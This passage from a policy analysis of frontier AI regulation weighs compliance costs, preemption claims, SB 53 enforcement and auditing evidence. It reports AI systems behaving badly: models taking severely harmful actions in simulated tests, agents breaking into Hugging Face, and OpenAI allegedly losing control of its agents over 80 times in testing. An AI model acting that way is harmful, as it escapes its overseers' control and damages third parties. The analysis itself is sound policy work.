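Other facts support the cautious view more clearly. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, and it considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its newer models also did better in a simulated test based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate is high, and Anthropic warns that the simulated results may not carry over to the real world.

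After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged that reports from two companies don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". That was fair at the time, but the later Medicare case and the 100 or so other organisations that OpenAI contacted make a pattern more likely, at least at one company.

How much this should raise an estimate of p depends on how often a small break-in turns into a large one. If one in 1,000 does, ten break-ins a year would mean a yearly probability of disaster of about 1%, and 100 would mean nearly 10%. Nobody has measured that fraction, and it could be far lower. A regulator could at least count the break-ins, but the state laws would not require most of them to be reported.

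## What AI rules cost developers, entrants and users

C, the cost side of the first section's inequality, combines paperwork, delay, new companies kept out of the market and benefits that users never get. Both sides of the debate often quote an estimate of one of these as if it were the total.

### What the paperwork costs

California's official analyses of SB 53 estimate the law's cost to the state but not to developers. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 2025 analysis, reprinted by GovBuddy, estimated that the state justice department would need eight staff and about $2 million a year under a version of the bill that still required audits. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's later request of $2.2 million for those eight posts and $618,000 for two more at the Office of Emergency Services, a total of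 about seven cents per Californian.

The most detailed estimate of developers' costs is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which it considered the most burdensome version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would hire five extra people for three months per model at San Francisco salaries, that testing would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in computing power, and that a model might fail its first outside evaluation and need a second.

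| Training operations | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find them cheap. It also counted only work that developers weren't already doing and left out the cost of any delay.

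A critic of regulation also arrived at a small number. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take each developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Even at $300 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $840,000. Rinehart got these numbers by asking several language models to read the bill, which is a weak method, and the bill was then more burdensome than the law New York eventually passed. Still, it is reassuring that a supporter and an opponent, using different methods, both estimated costs far below $10 million.

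Official estimates of compliance burdens can be unreliable. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines the reporting rule proposed under President Biden. The Commerce Department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three business groups called that a serious underestimate, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Rinehart also cites a federal audit of 200 official burden estimates, which found large errors in both directions.

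The number of companies a rule covers can affect its total cost more than the amount each company spends. For California's new privacy rules, state-commissioned economists estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours and cost $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to do one, they would spend $354 million in the first year. Fifteen frontier developers spending $10 million each would spend $150 million in total.

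When a law requires particular safeguards, paperwork becomes a minor part of the cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice goes far beyond current industry practice, so complying with it probably costs more than publishing a framework. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs. If a law required the same of a developer spending $1 billion a year on the monitored activity, monitoring would cost about $200 million a year, more than a hundred times The Future Society's figure for a model.

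### The €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act

A much larger figure, €31 billion over five years, has circulated since 2021. Mueller gave it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which announced a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. He also claimed that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20% and that a small or medium-sized firm deploying one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

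Mueller based the total on a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners for the European Commission. The study found that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment, although CEPS expected only about 10% of systems to count as high-risk. This correction alone reduces the total from €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% figure also applies only to a company that did none of the required work already, so the true total would be lower still.

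The rest of the dispute was about quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to check its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller counted the cost of setting one up, while Commission staff called this misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. CEPS put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. A five-person startup is unlikely to have such a system and would have to pay the full cost, though the Commission may have been right about most companies.

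The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives a later estimate of €3.3 billion a year from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade body. The European Commission has accepted that its digital rules cost too much. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) presents changes that the Commission says could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though the changes cover more than the AI Act.

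The 2021 figures have little to do with frontier developers. They are cost estimates for a proposal that mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as assessing students, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. ACT | The App Association (2025) still cites the 17% figure in a warning about what American state laws could cost small businesses, without adding that it applies in full only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements.

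### Why fixed costs favour large companies

If complying with a law costs $10 million a year regardless of company size, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the law takes 20% of the smaller company's profit and 0.5% of the larger one's. The Future Society's estimates follow the same pattern. Relative to a model's cost, the compliance burden is 19 times as heavy for the smallest model in its table as for the largest.

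A revenue threshold protects small companies from these costs, but a company that crosses it faces them all at once. A company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would take on $10 million in costs for $2 million in extra revenue. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that an unusually large number of French firms stay just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin.

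The effect is probably weaker in AI. A developer that expects its revenue to double next year won't limit its growth to save $10 million, and splitting into two companies wouldn't help because the state laws count the revenue of affiliates. Legislators could also phase the duties in as revenue grows. California does this to a small extent by requiring a limited transparency report from developers that meet only the compute threshold. The Senate's analysis of the final bill, also reprinted by GovBuddy, includes the supporters' argument that even the full duties are minimal compared with what large companies already do voluntarily.

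If that is true, the thresholds exempt exactly the companies that would have to do new work to comply. This keeps compliance costs low but limits how much the law can change what companies do.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best causal evidence on how technology rules affect new companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including a lone programmer selling an app.

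In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared were no great loss. The fall in new apps matters more because nobody can tell in advance which will become popular, so halving their number also removes some future successes. Using a model of this process, Janssen and colleagues estimated that GDPR would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third.

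The exits and missing entries are easier to believe than the loss of a third of consumer surplus, which depends on the model's assumptions. The law affected developers worldwide at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and other changes to the store could account for part of the fall. The researchers didn't put a value on the privacy users gained.

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared the change in venture investment in the EU with the change in the United States over the same period. They estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of weekly deals by 17.6% and the money raised in an average deal by 39.6%.

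This method assumes that investment in Europe and America would have moved together without GDPR, so an unrelated American boom would look like damage in Europe. It also exaggerates the loss if investors moved money from Europe to America, because each dollar that moves lowers the European total and raises the American one. But American companies with European customers had to obey GDPR too, which would hide some of the damage. The study covers only the first months, when nobody knew how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

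Established companies also cut back their use of data. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. They calculated that this was equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. Part of the reduction was intended, since the GDPR was meant to make companies collect less data.

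*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) offers the clearest sign that GDPR helped large companies. It reports that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by about 15% shortly after the law took effect. Smaller suppliers lost the most business, and market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, websites were using nearly as many suppliers as before.

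The Center for Data Innovation complains that advocates of regulation deny its costs instead of arguing that the benefits justify them, and these studies support that complaint. An estimate of the hours needed to write a privacy policy would have left out almost all of this damage.

### What a delay costs users

The cost of delay depends on how quickly new models become more useful. Suppose each year's new models add g to the yearly value that people get from AI, and a rule makes every model arrive d years late. Users are then always d years behind, and the yearly loss is

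g × d

If g is $100 billion, a 90-day wait costs users about $25 billion a year and a 30-day wait about $8 billion. Either figure is hundreds of times any plausible paperwork bill. Nobody knows the value of g, and it could be much smaller if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, organisations take years to make use of the models they already have. But a duty to publish a document on the day of release needn't delay the release. In that case d is zero, and so is the cost of waiting, whatever the value of g.

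Action by Italy's privacy regulator made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the effect of losing access by comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block.

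In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists studied more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Italy's month-long ban in 2023 evidently did little lasting harm to programming there. The same ban would probably disrupt much more today, because programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents.

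### The comparison with drug approval

Opponents of pre-deployment approval often call it "an FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration. Until 1962, drug makers had to prove only that new drugs were safe. Congress then required them to prove that the drugs worked too. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards, with little evidence that the law had kept out ineffective ones. He concluded that patients lost much more by going without new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones.

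Drug research also became less productive in countries without the new law, so Peltzman's comparison of the years before and after 1962 overstates the law's effect. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that productivity fell in both, but much more steeply in the United States. Regulation therefore probably explains a substantial part of the US decline.

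A 1992 reform gives better evidence on the effect of delay alone. Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and had it work to deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the resulting faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn caused the loss of no more than 56,000 years of life.

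This suggests that the FDA had been too slow, as advocates of regulatory caution would expect, and that much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. A legislature can therefore speed up approval by paying for enough staff. Deadlines, however, can make approval less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. An AI testing centre with few staff and a strict deadline could likewise approve unsafe systems.

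Medical devices may be a closer comparison than drugs. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk device of a new kind took about seven months (34%) longer to get approval than later devices of that kind. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval became faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Small firms were also less likely to be first, as one would expect if a long and uncertain wait is hardest on companies with little money.

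Almost every frontier model would be in the position of the first device, because people have not yet agreed on what makes a model safe enough to release. Stern's result therefore supports Londoño's complaint about approval without a standard. It is also a reason for the government to write the standard before it requires approval.

### The cost of differing state laws

Companies that operate nationally may have to follow many state laws at once. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer asks Congress to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output.

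These concerns are about broad laws such as Colorado's, which covers companies that use AI for important decisions about people. The entrepreneur in the dorm room would have no obligations under the frontier laws, which cover only models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The number of state AI laws is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because only three states have frontier safety laws.

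The cost of an extra state law depends on whether a company can reuse its earlier compliance work. Suppose a safety framework and its supporting tests cost $5 million, and adapting them to each state costs another $500,000. Complying in three states would cost $6.5 million, and complying in all fifty would cost $30 million. If the laws differed so much that the company had to start again for each state, complying in all fifty would cost $250 million.

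California's and New York's frontier AI laws are similar enough that complying with both may add little cost. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes their scopes as identical, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this alignment could make it easier to comply in several states. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the deadlines for reporting incidents still differ, but a company can satisfy both laws by meeting New York's shorter one.

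Contradictory laws are a bigger problem, since no amount of spending lets a company obey both. At a December 2026 panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pointed to rules that require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He warned that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. His example comes from online safety law, and the three frontier laws don't appear to contain a similar conflict. At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, defended the states as laboratories that can test different approaches for Congress. Costs stay low when states copy California, but if they all do, they no longer test different approaches.

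### The claim that preemption would save $600 billion

The largest estimate of what state AI laws cost comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which claims that preempting those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CFO Dive notes that the association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

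About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper government contracts. CCIA starts from its own finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. It assumes that uniform rules would increase AI use at professional services firms by a fifth, making those firms 3% more productive. It then takes 3% of the $1.3 trillion that the government would pay them over ten years.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, which CCIA calculates as follows.

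1. It takes an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year.
2. It treats official GDP projections as the outcome if state laws survive, and those projections plus the entire gain from AI as the outcome if Congress preempts them.
3. It assumes that the government collects 17.3% of the difference in tax, which is $114 billion in 2035, and adds up the amounts for each year.

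The second step produces almost the whole result. It credits preemption with everything AI is expected to add to the economy by 2035, which would be right only if AI added nothing while states could still regulate it. The Penn Wharton sentence that CCIA quotes is about the effect of AI and doesn't mention state law. CCIA writes that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year period, which is a weaker claim than its arithmetic implies.

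If state laws would instead destroy 5% of AI's contribution to the economy, preemption would bring in $28 billion in tax revenue over the whole period. At 1%, it would bring in less than $6 billion. Nobody has measured the real percentage. It could be significant for broad laws on the use of AI, but laws that require a few developers to publish documents could hardly have much effect on whether an accountant in Texas uses a chatbot.

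The total also depends heavily on CCIA's other inputs. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. In the later version, the saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because CCIA lowered its estimate of AI's effect on productivity, while the tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The earlier version also understated the effect of faster growth. It treated an increase in the yearly growth rate as a constant $120 billion a year, although faster growth accumulates and would add about ten times that by the tenth year.

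The $600 billion figure is based on CCIA's own assumptions, and no independent body produced it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A national standard could still be worthwhile because it would spare companies duplicate work and uncertainty. Those savings would be far smaller than $600 billion, and floor preemption would provide only some of them.

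### How far the evidence applies to frontier developers

The percentages from the GDPR studies don't apply to disclosure laws. GDPR restricted how an enormous number of organisations used data, which many of them depended on to make money. SB 53 covers a handful of companies and leaves them free to train and sell the same models as before. An app that earns $2,000 a year can't survive a $5,000 legal bill, but that bill is trivial for a developer that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model with 10^26 operations.

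Investors' reactions are more likely to carry over. A venture capitalist who finances a new laboratory cares about the rules it will face after it succeeds, so exempting the laboratory today doesn't remove the whole effect on investment. That effect should be small if the future cost is a few million dollars a year and large if the company might one day need a government's permission to release its product. Uncertainty would increase the effect, as it may have done in the first months of GDPR.

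The drug evidence is relevant to licensing but has almost no bearing on disclosure. Even for licensing, a proposed wait of 60 or 90 days is much shorter than the years a drug spends in trials. But AI models go out of date much faster than drugs. A three-month delay takes up about 2% of the sales period for a drug that sells for 12 years under patent, and half the sales period for a model that a better one replaces after six months. The delay would hurt the developer less if its rivals also had to wait, though users would still lose three months of use.

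The direct estimates are therefore the better guide for disclosure. If 15 developers each release two models a year at $1.5 million in added work per model, they spend $45 million a year, and state officials spend a few million more. Suppose the total is $50 million and the feared loss from a disaster is $1 trillion. A law that prevents 1% of the harm is worth its cost if the yearly probability of disaster exceeds 0.5%. If it prevents only 0.1%, the probability has to exceed 5%.

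## Whether disclosure and audits reduce risk

A law that costs $50 million a year is still a waste if it prevents nothing, and publishing a document doesn't by itself make a model safer. Disclosure reduces risk through a chain of four steps:

1. The developer publishes something that reveals a problem.
2. Someone with the skill to understand it reads it.
3. A regulator, journalist, customer or investor puts pressure on the developer.
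4. The developer changes what it does.

Suppose the chances of success at these steps are 40%, 75%, 50% and 50%. Disclosure would then fix 7.5% of the problems. Finding a skilled reader every time would raise this only to 10%, while doubling the chance that the document reveals the problem would raise it to 15%. Legislators can therefore gain the most by improving the weakest step.

Disclosure requirements sometimes lead companies to improve their safeguards before outsiders put any pressure on them. A manager who has to describe a safeguard in public may improve it first to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders would never see this happen, so counting fines and scandals understates what a disclosure law achieves.

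### The first year of SB 53

Large developers published safety frameworks under California's SB 53, but the frameworks vary greatly in how much they reveal. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier commits OpenAI to particular safeguards.

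Elon Musk's xAI promised much less than its competitors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says the company complies with SB 53 through a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors, and he doubts that New York's regulator, a state financial agency, could impose detailed requirements on software companies in California.

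The second step of the chain has worked better, because at least one watchdog reads these documents closely. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own rules when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cyber risk. The company had put this model in that category, but the Midas Project saw no sign of the safeguards.

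OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity. Even a public rule is hard to enforce when the company that wrote it also interprets it and does its own testing.

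The Midas Project's later allegations are simpler. By mid-September, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. It did test GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had made famous. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

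Even if the Midas Project is right, the fine would be small. If a court counted each of the 12 missing ratings (three releases in four areas) as a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million.

OpenAI faced these accusations because it had made specific promises, while xAI's vague framework leaves it in a safer legal position.

### What California has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had not announced any cases under SB 53 by early December, ten months after the first allegation. His office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

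The state reacted much more strongly to the break-in at Hugging Face. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its involvement, several states' attorneys general sent the company a letter that drew on Hugging Face's technical report (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued on 16 November.

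CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta's lawsuit relies on older laws, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state sue over business practices that break other statutes. SB 53 could therefore still come up in court. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack.

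Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of SB 53's $1 million maximum. More importantly, he wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Advocates of regulatory caution can fairly cite the case as evidence that general law reaches AI companies without a frontier statute, though the lawsuit concerns harm that has already happened.

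Bonta's main objection about transparency is that OpenAI told the state too little. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, disclosure failed even though prosecutors had the power to demand documents.

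OpenAI's spokesman also said that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the point is serious. OpenAI's detailed published reports on the break-in gave prosecutors material to use against it. A rival that had similar incidents and kept quiet would have avoided this trouble. Requiring every developer to report such incidents would remove most of the advantage of silence, provided the state could catch companies that didn't report.

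Outsiders can sometimes catch breakouts that AI companies have not disclosed. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. SB 53 helps a little because the state must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains.

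Publicity about the attack also changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). So far, news of an actual incident has produced far more pressure than any safety framework.

### Restaurant grades and water reports

Researchers have studied disclosure for much longer in other fields. In 1998, Los Angeles County began introducing cards with hygiene letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared cities in the county that made the cards compulsory at different times, and compared hospital admissions there with those in the rest of California. It found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions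 for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard example of disclosure that works.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more years of hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found no support for attributing the 20% fall to the grades. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced them, so cases would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other Southern California counties had the same apparent improvement without changing their grading.

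This removes the best evidence that the grades made anyone healthier, though it doesn't prove they were useless. Inspection scores still rose, but that could reflect cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating longer safety frameworks or better scores on a transparency index as reductions in risk.

The evidence from drinking water is more encouraging. A 1996 US law required water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants, and larger suppliers had to mail it. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that requiring suppliers to mail the reports reduced serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can't easily change their water company, so the improvement probably came from embarrassment or political pressure, which are also the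 main pressures that outsiders can put on an AI developer. However, suppliers collect many of the water samples themselves, so some of the improvement could come from more favourable sampling.

Even a large effect of disclosure on water quality or restaurant hygiene would be weak evidence that SB 53 works. A water report compares a measured quantity with a legal limit that the supplier didn't choose, and a restaurant grade is a single letter that customers see at the door. Under SB 53, companies publish long documents in which each company chooses its own measurements and limits.

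### Auditors whom the polluter pays

An audit can fix the first two steps of the chain, because the auditor has inside access and the skill to understand what it finds, but this helps only if the auditor reports honestly. The best experiment on this question took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

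For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued as before. For the other, they changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
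- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had been writing down figures just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

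The experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment and repeat measurements, but an example shows how they could work together. Suppose an honest bad report gives an AI auditor a 40% chance of losing a client worth $15 million in future fees, an expected cost of $6 million. Hiding the problem carries a 5% chance of losing a licence worth $50 million, an expected cost of $2.5 million, so the auditor does better by hiding it. If a regulator repeats enough of the work to catch 20% of false reports, the expected cost of hiding the problem rises to $10 million, and the auditor does better by reporting it. If the government assigns auditors, an honest report no longer costs the auditor a client, so even a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to make honest reporting the better choice.

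Credit-rating agencies, which Stout compares to AI verifiers, have the same conflict of interest. According to a 2011 US Senate investigation, the agencies gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 and later downgraded over 90% of them to junk. Bad forecasts of house prices, as well as the conflict of interest, contributed to that failure.

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still find those audits useful. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Letting clients pay their auditors may therefore be tolerable if someone else checks the auditors' work. This arrangement would be harder to make work in frontier AI because there are only about five leading developers, and an auditor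 that loses one as a client could lose a fifth of its income.

### Who would choose the AI auditor

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says both large developers and safety advocates already accept disclosure and third-party auditing. Developers and advocates agree much less about who should choose the auditor and what should happen after a bad report.

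Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, resemble the old Gujarat system in that the developer hires and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, with only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to restrain them. He attributes this to Illinois's lack of capacity to run a complex technical programme for companies based in other states, not to the drafting of the law.

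Bullock proposes federal rulemaking. The Great American AI Act draft would have required each large developer to hire at least one verification body licensed by CAISI, the federal testing centre, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). CAISI would have had to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, funding disclosure, minimum audit requirements and loss of licences. The Commerce Department could also have set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks, which would address cursory frameworks like xAI's.

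These powers would help only if officials use them. Bullock himself notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally sounded sceptical of AI safety concerns. Rules on conflicts of interest could also be weak, requiring only disclosure. The Gujarat auditors' conflict was already public, since everyone knew who paid them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the draft's successor, each of the largest developers would still hire a licensed verifier "of its choice", according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill. Every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's safety practices adequately reduce catastrophic risk and send its report to the company and the government at the same time. This is a useful protection because the company can't ask for changes after reading the final version. Other large developers would need only an auditor's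 certificate that they follow their own frameworks.

King expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might also call a verifier slow because it is thorough. The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason to be thorough anyway, and the strength of that threat depends on how often the government repeats the verifier's work. If the statute lets developers choose their verifier, an agency would have difficulty taking that choice away by regulation.

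Trahan's revision of the bill would have the government assign the evaluators, which is the change closest to the Gujarat experiment. ARI would start with government examiners, because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. Private verifiers would take on some of the work in stages. In the final stage, two of them would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Any difference between their findings would suggest that one of them might be unreliable. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself to check the quality of the private ones.

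Assigning evaluators has met resistance before. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to certain securities. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission has never adopted it.

California legislators proposed two other designs in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have made a certificate much more valuable, increasing the pressure on auditors to grant one. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A public register could expose the worst auditors, but companies would still have chosen and paid their own.

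### What happens after a bad report

Even an honest audit may not lead a developer to fix anything. Bullock found that the June draft let CAISI penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier or hand over records, but didn't clearly require the developer to fix what the verifier found. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes the verification model, praised the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The plants in Gujarat probably cut their pollution because honest reports went to a regulator that could punish them.

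An audit's usefulness also depends on what the auditor has to judge. An auditor who checks only compliance would have noticed OpenAI's missing risk tiers at once, but would have to pass a company that followed a cursory framework. Only an auditor who judges adequacy could object to the framework itself. ARI would never delegate that judgement to a private firm, because judging adequacy amounts to deciding how much risk the public should bear.

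### What a safety test can miss

The Gujarat engineers could measure a chimney's emissions and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI auditors have neither a comparable instrument nor an agreed limit. Stout similarly objects that licensed verification only works if the law's categories are precise enough to audit. He concedes that in simulations, verification seemed to push companies to deal with underlying problems instead of just defending themselves.

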